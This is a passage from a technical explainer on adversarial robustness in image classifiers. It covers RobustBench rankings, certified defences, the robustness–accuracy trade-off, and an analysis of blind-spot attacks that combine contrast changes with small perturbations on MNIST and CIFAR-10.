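Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the loss stays the same and remains just as useful to the attacker. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. It uses no gradient, so it can succeed where a defence has hidden the gradient.

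A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows how each extra attack can lower the score. A robust network correctly classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images, or 92%. The first attack fooled it on 19 of these, leaving 54%, and the second fooled it on one more, leaving 52%. Ordinary PGD had left 58%. Another attack could lower the score further but not raise it, so the score is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

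RobustBench ranks defences using AutoAttack. To be included, a network must in general have non-zero gradients, must give the same output every time for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop before answering. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks and list the lowest accuracy found. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first in the CIFAR-10 table, but an attack that took account of its special component reduced its score to 73.10%.

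The table below compares the original adversarially trained network with the top-ranked networks in spring 2026, using the same ℓ∞ budgets as before. The original network's score comes from an early version of the ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
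| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader, spring 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary training | ImageNet | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| Leader, spring 2026 | ImageNet | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Both leaders use adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), is a very large residual network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The ImageNet leader, by Xu and colleagues, first learns to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones with parts missing, then is adversarially trained as a classifier. It is much larger than the ordinary ImageNet model in the table, which explains how it can also have higher clean accuracy. The ranking may be missing newer work, because its code had not changed since March 2025 when the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms checked it that August.

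### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence proves, for a given input, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robustness, while robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Certified training, which Wong and Kolter helped to introduce, makes the network easy to check. The simplest version replaces each pixel value with the interval of values an attacker could give it, and calculates the resulting interval at every later layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack can succeed. But the calculated intervals are too wide. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a later layer subtracts it from a copy of itself, the answer is always zero, but interval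 arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors grow from layer to layer, and training a network to keep them small reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need* (2022) reports about 52% clean accuracy and 35% certified accuracy.

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that this answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

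```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Since p comes from sampling, the guarantee holds only with high probability, usually 99.9%.

Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classifying the image. At the same budget on CIFAR-10, they certified about 65%, while the leading network on RobustBench has 84.97% robust accuracy. Smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks, because on CIFAR-10 a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5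 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 2.3/255, and the usual budget is 8/255.

Adversarially trained networks therefore score higher, but part of the difference arises because attacks, unlike proofs, can miss errors. The true robustness of the CIFAR-10 leader could be below 73.71%, although years of attacks on similar networks suggest it isn't far below.

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains how *Shadow Attack*, by Ghiasi and colleagues, exploits this. The attack changes an image by more than the certified budget, but so smoothly that people hardly notice, and the defence then certifies the wrong label.

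### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network with ordinary training scores 76.52% on clean images, while an adversarially trained version with 34.96% robust accuracy scores 64.02%. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where the two conflict. The label is +1 or −1, and the first input equals the label 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak inputs, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak input barely predicts the label, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.06 (an ℓ∞ constraint) can shift every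 weak input from one class's average to the other's. The weak inputs then have the same distribution as those of the wrong class, while the first input hardly changes.

A classifier that uses only the first input has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. To do better on clean data, a classifier has to rely on the weak inputs when they indicate a different class from the first, and an attacker can make them do so in 95% of cases. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% clean accuracy, for example, robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit applies to every classifier.

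The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be avoidable for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was about 0.21. Two ε-balls at the usual budget overlap only if their centres are within 0.063 of each other, so some function can label all these images correctly throughout their balls. The paper therefore attributes the lost accuracy to training methods. However, distances between samples can't show whether the classes would remain distinguishable after an attack on new images. Samples from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would also be far apart, because at least one of their 10,000 noisy features nearly always differs a lot, yet the trade-off is unavoidable there.

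*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that adversarial training can increase error on clean inputs in linear regression, even when a perfect predictor exists. This happens because a limited training set doesn't contain enough information to determine that predictor.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation better than they fit a fixed limit. In the tables of Croce and colleagues, a network design called WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy with ordinary training. A robust version from 2019 had 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, and by 2023 another had 92.44% and 67.31%. Both numbers rose largely because of extra training data, so much of the earlier loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, the highest clean accuracy for a robust network of this design in the tables is 93.69%, still below the ordinary network's.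 At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one robust network exceeds the ordinary network's clean accuracy, with 95.16% clean and 83.68% robust accuracy.

### Other norms and larger budgets

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by about 16 times the maximum used in ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value a little, which moves the image more than three times as far in ℓ2 distance as the ℓ2 budget allows. Each attacker can make perturbations that the other cannot, so Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other norms.

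Developers can train against several norms at once, with some trade-offs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that training against three norms on CIFAR-10 gave 47% accuracy when the attacker could use any of them, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. The attacker may also use a larger budget than the developer planned for, and training doesn't require the network to resist perturbations beyond the training budget. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training had over 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 47% at 0.031.

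### What "among the most effective" means

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call adversarial training the most common and effective empirical approach to improving adversarial robustness. "Empirical" means that the evidence comes from testing against attacks, not from proofs. In their comparison of 229 trained networks, adversarial training usually beat methods designed specifically to withstand random perturbations, though those methods kept higher clean accuracy.

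Adversarial training is considered effective relative to other defences. Among defences that researchers have attacked hard, it produces the networks that classify the largest share of test images correctly when the attacker uses the same norm and budget as in training and the test images resemble the training images. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as one of the few defences to keep any advantage under adaptive attack, "despite its poor performance".

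Even the CIFAR-10 leader misclassifies 6% of images without an attack, and AutoAttack fools it on about 21% of the rest, using changes that wouldn't mislead a person. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). The leader's 73.71% accuracy under attack is an average over the whole test set, so it can't show whether the failures are concentrated among images that differ from the training data.

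## Are test images farther from the training data easier to attack?

In adversarially trained networks, attacks succeed more often on test images that lie far from the training images. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly on four datasets. It's less clear whether the distance causes the weakness, because an unusual image may also be hard to tell from another class.

### The nearest-neighbour distance

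Let h(x) be the list of features that a network computes for an image x. Zhang and colleagues define the distance from a test image x to the training set as

```
D(x) = (1/k) · ( ‖h(x) - h(x₁)‖₂ + ... + ‖h(x) - h(x_k)‖₂ )
```

where x₁ to x_k are the k training images whose features are closest to h(x). They mostly use k = 5. On CIFAR-10, they take the features from the last pooling layer, from which the network computes its class scores. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they use the first fully connected layer.

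This example uses two features per image, though real networks produce hundreds or thousands. Suppose a test image has the features (0, 0) and six training images have the features (1, 0), (0, 2), (−3, 0), (0, −4), (3, 4) and (6, 8). Their distances from the test image are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The five smallest average 3, so D = 3. A test image at (10, 0) would have a D of about 9.4.

The formula does not use labels, so an image of a frog whose five nearest neighbours are all birds counts as close to the training data, even though those neighbours would probably lead the network to misclassify it.

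### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, as well as networks they trained in the same way for Fashion-MNIST and German traffic signs. They used the attack from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). This attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the experimenter then checks whether it fits the budget, whereas PGD searches within a fixed ε-ball. Zhang and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack generally needed smaller perturbations than PGD.

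The ℓ∞ version of the attack minimises

```
c · f(x + δ)  +  Σ max(|δᵢ| - τ, 0)
```

If the attack only needs to produce a wrong label, f can be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, or zero if that difference is negative. The sum penalises every pixel change larger than a threshold τ, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack starts with a tiny c and doubles it until the label changes. The threshold starts at 1. Each time the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from the solution it just found. After 33 reductions, τ is below 8/255.

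A simpler attack would penalise the ℓ∞ norm directly, but Carlini and Wagner found that this works very poorly. The norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty acts only on the first. One step can shrink the first change while the second grows to 0.51, and the next step can do the reverse, so the search goes back and forth without making progress.

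Zhang and colleagues started each attack both from the test image plus random noise and from a uniform grey image, in case the gradient near the test image was useless. As usual, they attacked only correctly classified images, and they counted an attack as successful only if the change to the image stayed within the budget used in training, which was 8/255 for the traffic signs.

### Success rates by distance

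They then sorted the test images into bins by distance and calculated the attack success rate in each bin. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the success rate rises with distance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images are close to the training data and the attack fails on them, while most of the successes are among the more distant images. The trend also appears in a small CIFAR-10 network with certified training, so it isn't limited to PGD training.

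These comparisons are the paper's best evidence because the network, budget and attack are the same in every bin. The trend appears whether distance is measured with features from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, and on CIFAR-10 it holds for k = 5, 10, 100 and 1,000.

CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so an average over k = 1,000 neighbours measures how far an image is from most of the training data, not whether there is a gap in the data right around it. If both versions of the distance give the same trend, the trend can't show whether the overall distance or the local gap matters.

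Zhang and colleagues present the trend as bar charts, without a correlation coefficient, and the most distant bins hold few images. The CIFAR-10 attack also missed some vulnerable images, which could be in any bin. It succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified images, but Zhang and colleagues' figures for 20-step PGD imply that PGD fools the network on more than 42% of them.

They also estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images are in blind spots, but they don't say how far from the training data a blind spot begins. If a blind spot is defined as wherever attacks succeed, then saying that an image is in one doesn't explain why attacks on it succeed.

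### Comparing whole datasets

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training works better on datasets whose test images more closely resemble their training images. They measured the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which TRADES also uses. For two distributions p and q, it is the average of log(p/q) over points drawn from p. Suppose half of a class's training images show the object from the front and half from the side. If the test images split 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.02, and if they split 80 to 20, it is 0.22.

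Image features don't fall into two distinct groups, so the researchers had to estimate the distributions. They reduced the features to a few dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and placed a small Gaussian on each point to get a smooth density. For each class, they calculated the divergence of the test density from the training density, then averaged the results over the classes.

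As a second measure, they computed the normalised distance shown in the table. They rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, averaged the distances from the test images to the training set, and divided by the square root of the number of features.

| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |
| KL divergence, adversarially trained features | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
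| KL divergence, ordinary features | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Normalised distance | 0.423 | 0.399 | 0.672 |
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

The success rates rise in the same order as both sets of divergences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how concentrated the data are, not on how hard they are to classify, since attacks succeeded less often on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST even though Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify.

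This is weak evidence. Three datasets would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and these three don't follow that order when distance is normalised, because MNIST has a smaller distance than Fashion-MNIST but a higher success rate. The attack budgets also differ. A larger budget can't lower the success rate on a fixed network, so 6.4% at a budget of 0.1 and 9.7% at 0.3 don't show which dataset is easier to defend.

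Leaving out misclassified images also makes the Fashion-MNIST network look more robust than it is. The network gets 14% of the test images wrong before any attack, and many of those would probably have been the easiest to attack. If all misclassified images count as failures, robust accuracy is about 81% on Fashion-MNIST and 89% on MNIST, whereas Fashion-MNIST scores higher when they are left out.

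CIFAR-10's test images are the farthest from their training data on every measure, and it has the lowest robust accuracy, about 54%. But unlike the other two datasets, it consists of colour photographs, has four times as many numbers per image, and was tested with a different kind of network. Any of these differences could contribute to the lower accuracy.

### Distant or ambiguous?

An attack within the budget ε can succeed only if the image's input margin, its distance to the model's nearest decision boundary, is at most ε. The trend Zhang and colleagues found therefore means that images far from the training data tend to have small input margins.

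Test images far from the training data can be easier to attack for two reasons. The first is that few training examples lie nearby to determine where the network's decision boundary should go. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) gives this explanation for why adversarial examples are common in sparsely sampled regions. The second reason is ambiguity. A sloppy 4 that is almost a 9 is unlike most training digits, and even a perfect classifier would have to draw a boundary close to it.

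Suppose a single feature separates frogs from birds. The training frogs cluster around 0, the training birds cluster around 10, and the boundary is at 5. Test frogs at 4 and −4 are equally far from the training frogs, but the frog at 4 is one unit from the boundary and the frog at −4 is nine units away. If most of the distant images in a test set are like the frog at 4, attacks will succeed more often on distant images even if training data coverage has no effect.

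More training data could fix poor coverage but not ambiguity. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves a version of this for classifiers that predict the majority label of the k nearest training examples. Where the true label is uncertain and k stays fixed, the classifier's robustness approaches zero as the training set grows, because examples with both labels get closer together and a tiny change to the input can flip the majority.

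An image's distance from the training data is hard to separate from its margin, the distance to the decision boundary. *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region* (2022) measured how far training images lay from the region of a network's feature space that held most of their class. Images far from this region tended to be vulnerable, but among the images that withstood the attack, the farther ones also got less confident predictions. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the margin itself as one measure of how well an example represents its dataset, so by that measure, unrepresentative examples are easier to attack by definition.

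Zhang and colleagues' check with the features of an ordinary network shows that the trend isn't an artefact of the attacked network's own features. It doesn't rule out ambiguity as the explanation, because an ambiguous image is likely to have ambiguous features in both networks.

### Later studies of individual images

The study closest to Zhang and colleagues' experiment measures rarity by memorisation instead of feature distance. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) call a training image atypical if networks label it correctly much less often when it is left out of the training set. If 90% of networks trained on a picture of a plate label it correctly, but only 30% of those trained without it do, the difference of 60 percentage points suggests that the networks memorised the picture because nothing else in the training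 set resembled it closely enough. A test image counts as atypical if networks label it correctly much less often when a single atypical training image is left out.

Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They counted a training image as atypical if its difference was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training images. During adversarial training, clean accuracy on the atypical test images gradually rose to nearly 40%, but robust accuracy stayed around 10%, even though the networks learned to resist most attacks on the atypical training images. On typical test images, one of these networks had 85% clean and 44% robust accuracy. Attacks therefore fooled it on roughly three quarters of the atypical test images that it classified correctly, and on about half of the typical ones.

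This fits the coverage explanation well. One or two similar training images were often enough for the network to recognise a test image, but not enough to protect it from attack. Still, Xu and colleagues didn't control for ambiguity. Some of their atypical images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. They also excluded from the typical group any test image that ordinary networks often get wrong, which would have removed many ambiguous images from that group only.

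Other researchers predict vulnerability from the logit margin alone, which is the gap between the network's two highest class scores. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared this with the estimated input margins of all 10,000 test images for a range of robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. For most of the networks, the two margins ranked the images similarly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At 0.86, the image with the larger logit margin in a pair also has the larger input margin about 93% of the time. Two of the networks had much weaker correlations.

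Ngnawé and colleagues didn't measure distance to the training data, so their results can't show whether distance adds anything to the prediction. Comparing near and distant images with equal margins wouldn't show whether poor coverage in the training data makes images vulnerable, because any such effect would come from smaller margins, and holding the margin fixed would hide it.

The model's confidence would be a poor proxy for ambiguity. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) looked for the images that needed the smallest perturbations to fool CIFAR networks trained without adversarial training. A detector trained on other networks' internal features found these images better than low confidence did.

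To measure ambiguity properly, researchers need to know where the true boundary between the classes lies. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used 66 million generated pictures of curves to train networks to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program can compute the correct answer and estimate how much the curve would have to change before the answer changed. Attacks on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy from about 99% to 13%, and succeeded almost regardless of how close a curve was to the true boundary.

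Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on pictures with random noise added, a defence that has worked much less well on photographs. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 93%. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly on curves near the true boundary, where people also struggle to see whether the curve crosses itself. Ambiguity can therefore explain most of the remaining failures when a network is robust and data are plentiful. But with 66 million examples, the experiment had few regions with sparse data where it could test the other explanation.

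Studies of "hard" training examples tend to mix the two explanations. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) define a hard example in their theory as one close to the decision boundary, but in their experiments they select hard images by how often networks misclassify them during training. Neither definition separates a rare but clear image from an ambiguous one. When their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images, its robust accuracy on test images started to fall rapidly. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising those images.

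A better test would compare images near the training data with images far from it that people find equally easy to label. Zhang and colleagues come closer to this in their other main experiment, where they alter the contrast and brightness of test images but the images remain easy to recognise.

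## Can a slight change of contrast or brightness undo the protection?

A slight change of contrast can undo the protection for handwritten digits. When Zhang and colleagues slightly lowered the contrast of MNIST test images, the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues still classified about 98% of them correctly. But attacks within the usual limit of 0.3 succeeded on 75.2% of those images, compared with 9.7% at the original contrast. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. The contrast change and the attack may instead combine to change pixels by more than the network learned to tolerate, a simpler explanation that also fits their results.

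### The blind-spot attack

The attack starts with an ordinary test image x and changes every pixel value in the same way:

```
x' = αx + β
```

Here α is close to 1 and β is close to 0. If the network still labels x' correctly and people can still read it easily, Zhang and colleagues run the Carlini–Wagner attack on x'. They measure the size of the perturbation from x', not from the original image.

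Their pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. On the more common scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel becomes 0.5(1 − α) + β and a white pixel becomes 0.5(1 + α) + β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, black becomes 0.05 and white becomes 0.95, so the image loses a little contrast. Raising β to 0.05 makes black 0.10 and leaves white at 1, so the digit stays white but its background is dark grey.

Lower contrast gives the attacker an obvious advantage, because black and white are closer together and each pixel can still move by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted successes under a stricter budget of αε, which is 0.27 when α = 0.9. This makes for a fair comparison, because

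```
x' + αδ = α(x + δ) + β
```

Attacking the low-contrast image within the stricter budget produces the same picture as attacking the original image within ε and then lowering the contrast.

| α | β | Black becomes | White becomes | Clean accuracy | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
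| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

For the mildest change, the stricter budget cuts the attack's success rate from 75.2% to 15.2%. It makes much less difference when the background turns grey. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the attack succeeds on 99.95% of images under either budget.

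The changes in the table are small by the standards of robustness research. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses contrast changes by themselves as attacks, multiplying pixel values by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9. The changes in the table do no harm alone, and the network fails only when someone also adds a perturbation.

### Generated images as starting points

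Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) described a more elaborate precursor to blind-spot attacks in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They trained a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a chosen class into a picture, so they didn't need to start from test images. They then searched for random numbers that made the generator produce, say, a 3 that the target network labelled as a 5. During the search, a separate classifier helped to keep the picture recognisable as a 3. Five crowd workers later labelled each picture, and the majority decided what it showed.

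Against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 85.2% of Song and colleagues' attempts produced a picture that fooled the network but that the workers still read as the intended digit. The best published attack on ordinary test images, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, succeeded 10.4% of the time. Song and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because their search isn't limited to small perturbations. It can use any digit the generator can draw, so the result doesn't mean that the network fails on 85% of unusual digits.

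Zhang and colleagues interpret the generated pictures as another way to find blind spots. But the network already misclassifies the generated pictures, whereas a blind-spot attack starts from a picture the network classifies correctly and tests whether the ε-ball around it is safe.

Other networks trained on MNIST classified most of the generated digits correctly. A network with the same design but ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and an adversarially trained residual network labelled 93.7% correctly. Gaps in the training data may make such errors possible, but which inputs are misclassified evidently depends on the network too.

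### Why a certificate doesn't carry over

Certified training didn't prevent either kind of attack. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has a proven limit of 5.8% on the success rate of attacks on test images at a budget of 0.1. Song and colleagues generated pictures that this network misclassified, and crowd workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of them. Song and colleagues point out that this doesn't break the original defence, because the proofs cover only small perturbations of given images.

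Zhang and colleagues also tested contrast changes on certified networks, including some they trained with a method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. That method prepares a network for small shifts in the whole data distribution, here with a budget of 2 in ℓ2 distance. The table gives attack success rates. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every row.

| Training method and dataset | Budget | Unchanged images | α = 0.9, β = 0 | α = 0.9, β = 0.05 | α = 0.9, β = 0.05, stricter budget |
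|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.1 | 6.4% | 25.7% | 62.6% | 55.95% |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.1 | 2.15% | 30.1% | 86.35% | 80.7% |
| Wong and Kolter, Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.1 | 6.85% | 34.25% | 69.95% | 65.2% |
| Sinha and colleagues, MNIST | ℓ2 2 | 12.2% | 45.25% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
| Sinha and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2 2 | 31.4% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 62.85% |

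A certificate from Wong and Kolter's method covers the ε-ball around one image. Setting α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raises black pixels by exactly 0.1 and leaves white pixels unchanged, so the changed image lies on the edge of the 0.1-ball around the original. If the original has a certificate for 0.1, that certificate proves that the network labels the changed image correctly, which helps explain why clean accuracy stays so high. But the certificate doesn't cover changes of more than 0.1 from a pixel's original value, and an attacker who starts from the changed image can raise a black background pixel to 0.2.

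Wong and Kolter's method makes the network provably robust around the training images, none of which has a grey background. The proofs are sound, but recalculating them for the grey MNIST images would fail to certify at least 86% of the correctly classified ones, because attacks on those images succeed and a valid certificate would rule that out.

### How far a pixel can move

The same reasoning applies to the adversarially trained MNIST network. None of the contrast changes moves a pixel by more than 0.30, so every changed image is still inside the original image's ε-ball. The attack can then move each pixel by up to 0.3 more, so a background pixel can end up differing from the original by its value after the contrast change plus the attack budget.

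Zhang and colleagues don't report this total. The table below gives it for both the usual and the stricter budgets, calculated from their published figures.

| New value of a black pixel | Attack budget | Total | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
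| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% and 94.85% |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.55% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.95% |

The success rate never falls as the total of background brightness and budget rises. Background brightness alone predicts it much less well. A background of 0.15 with a budget of 0.21 gives almost the same success rate as a background of 0.10 with a budget of 0.27, because the totals are almost equal (0.36 and 0.37). However, the rows aren't independent, since the usual and stricter counts come from the same contrast changes.

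White pixels seem to matter less. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, they stay at 1, and under the stricter budget an attacker can darken them only to 0.79, compared with 0.70 during training. The attack still succeeds 99.95% of the time, so the extra weakness must come mainly from brightening the background.

The success rate also generally rises with the total for the other ℓ∞ networks. For Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, it rises at every step, from 2.15% at a total of 0.10 to 86.35% at 0.20. For the adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network, it drops slightly once, from 19.15% at a total of 0.14 to 18.55% at 0.145. An ℓ2 budget can't be added up pixel by pixel in this way, but the contrast change can also move an image far in ℓ2 distance. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, each of the 784 pixels moves by up to 0.05, so the image can move by up to 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, compared with an attack budget of 2.

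If a blind-spot attack succeeds with a total of 0.35, the picture it finds is within 0.35 of the original test image, so an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.35 could find the same picture without any contrast change. When Mądry and colleagues ran ordinary attacks on their MNIST network with different budgets, its accuracy held up to 0.3 and had a "sharp drop shortly after". Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, compared it with a network of their own that rounds its inputs to black or white. The rounding network did worse at a budget of 0.3 but would have done better at 0.35.

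### Pixel thresholds

The sharp drop makes sense given the thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in the network's first layer. Each has the form max(0, ap − b), where p is the pixel value and a and b are constants. If a filter's threshold is t, an attacker with budget ε can't affect its output by changing a pixel that starts below t − ε.

Suppose the lowest threshold is 0.32. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.30, but the filters still output zero. If the background starts at 0.05, the filters still output zero before the attack, so the network treats the unattacked digit much as before. But the attacker can now raise background pixels to 0.35, and the filters start to respond. Each response is small, but there are hundreds of background pixels and the attacker can choose which ones to brighten. With a background of 0.30, the filters would still output zero before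 the attack, but almost any brightening would make them respond. Thresholds like these would produce the observed accuracy near 98% and attack success near 100%.

A threshold of 0.5 would be much safer. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the rounded value of only that 6%. An ordinarily trained network with this rounding step had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a multi-step gradient attack, similar to the adversarially trained network's. Schott and colleagues judge that Mądry and colleagues' defence is not much better than rounding. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that rounding gives comparable robustness with much less training time.

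*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that rounding pixels at 0.5 withstands perturbations of almost 0.5 on purely black and white images. Rounding should therefore also withstand many of the contrast changes. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, for example, an attacker could raise the background only to 0.40 and lower the strokes only to 0.70, so rounding would recover the original digit. The adversarially trained network fails on 93.65% of these images, apparently because it learned to tolerate little more than the perturbations of 0.3 used in training.

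### Poor coverage or a larger budget?

Zhang and colleagues concede that the blind-spot attack is outside the threat model used in adversarial training. If the same attacker chooses both the contrast and the perturbation, the combined change exceeds the 0.3 limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, had already evaded the network by dropping that limit. Their perturbations changed some pixels a lot but caused little visible distortion.

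Contrast can change without an attacker's involvement. If someone scans a digit on greyish paper, the grey background is part of the original input, and an attacker can still use the full perturbation budget. A user would reasonably expect a digit classifier to be as secure on that scan as on a clean one. The blind-spot attack therefore exposes a real weakness, even though it doesn't contradict the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for ordinary test images.

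It's harder to show that the weakness comes from distance to the training data. Blind spots are supposed to lie far from the training examples, but Zhang and colleagues used their own distance measure to compare original MNIST images with images whose contrast had been changed (α = 0.7, β = 0), and the two histograms were almost the same. The attack success rate, however, had risen from 9.7% to 98.6%. They conclude that a defender couldn't reliably detect blind-spot images by their distance. The result also weakens their explanation, since a distance that barely changes can't account for a large change in robustness.

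One could reply that the distance measure is flawed. A network that ignores dim pixels will compute similar features for a black background and a dark grey one, so distances between those features can't show whether the training set covers grey backgrounds.

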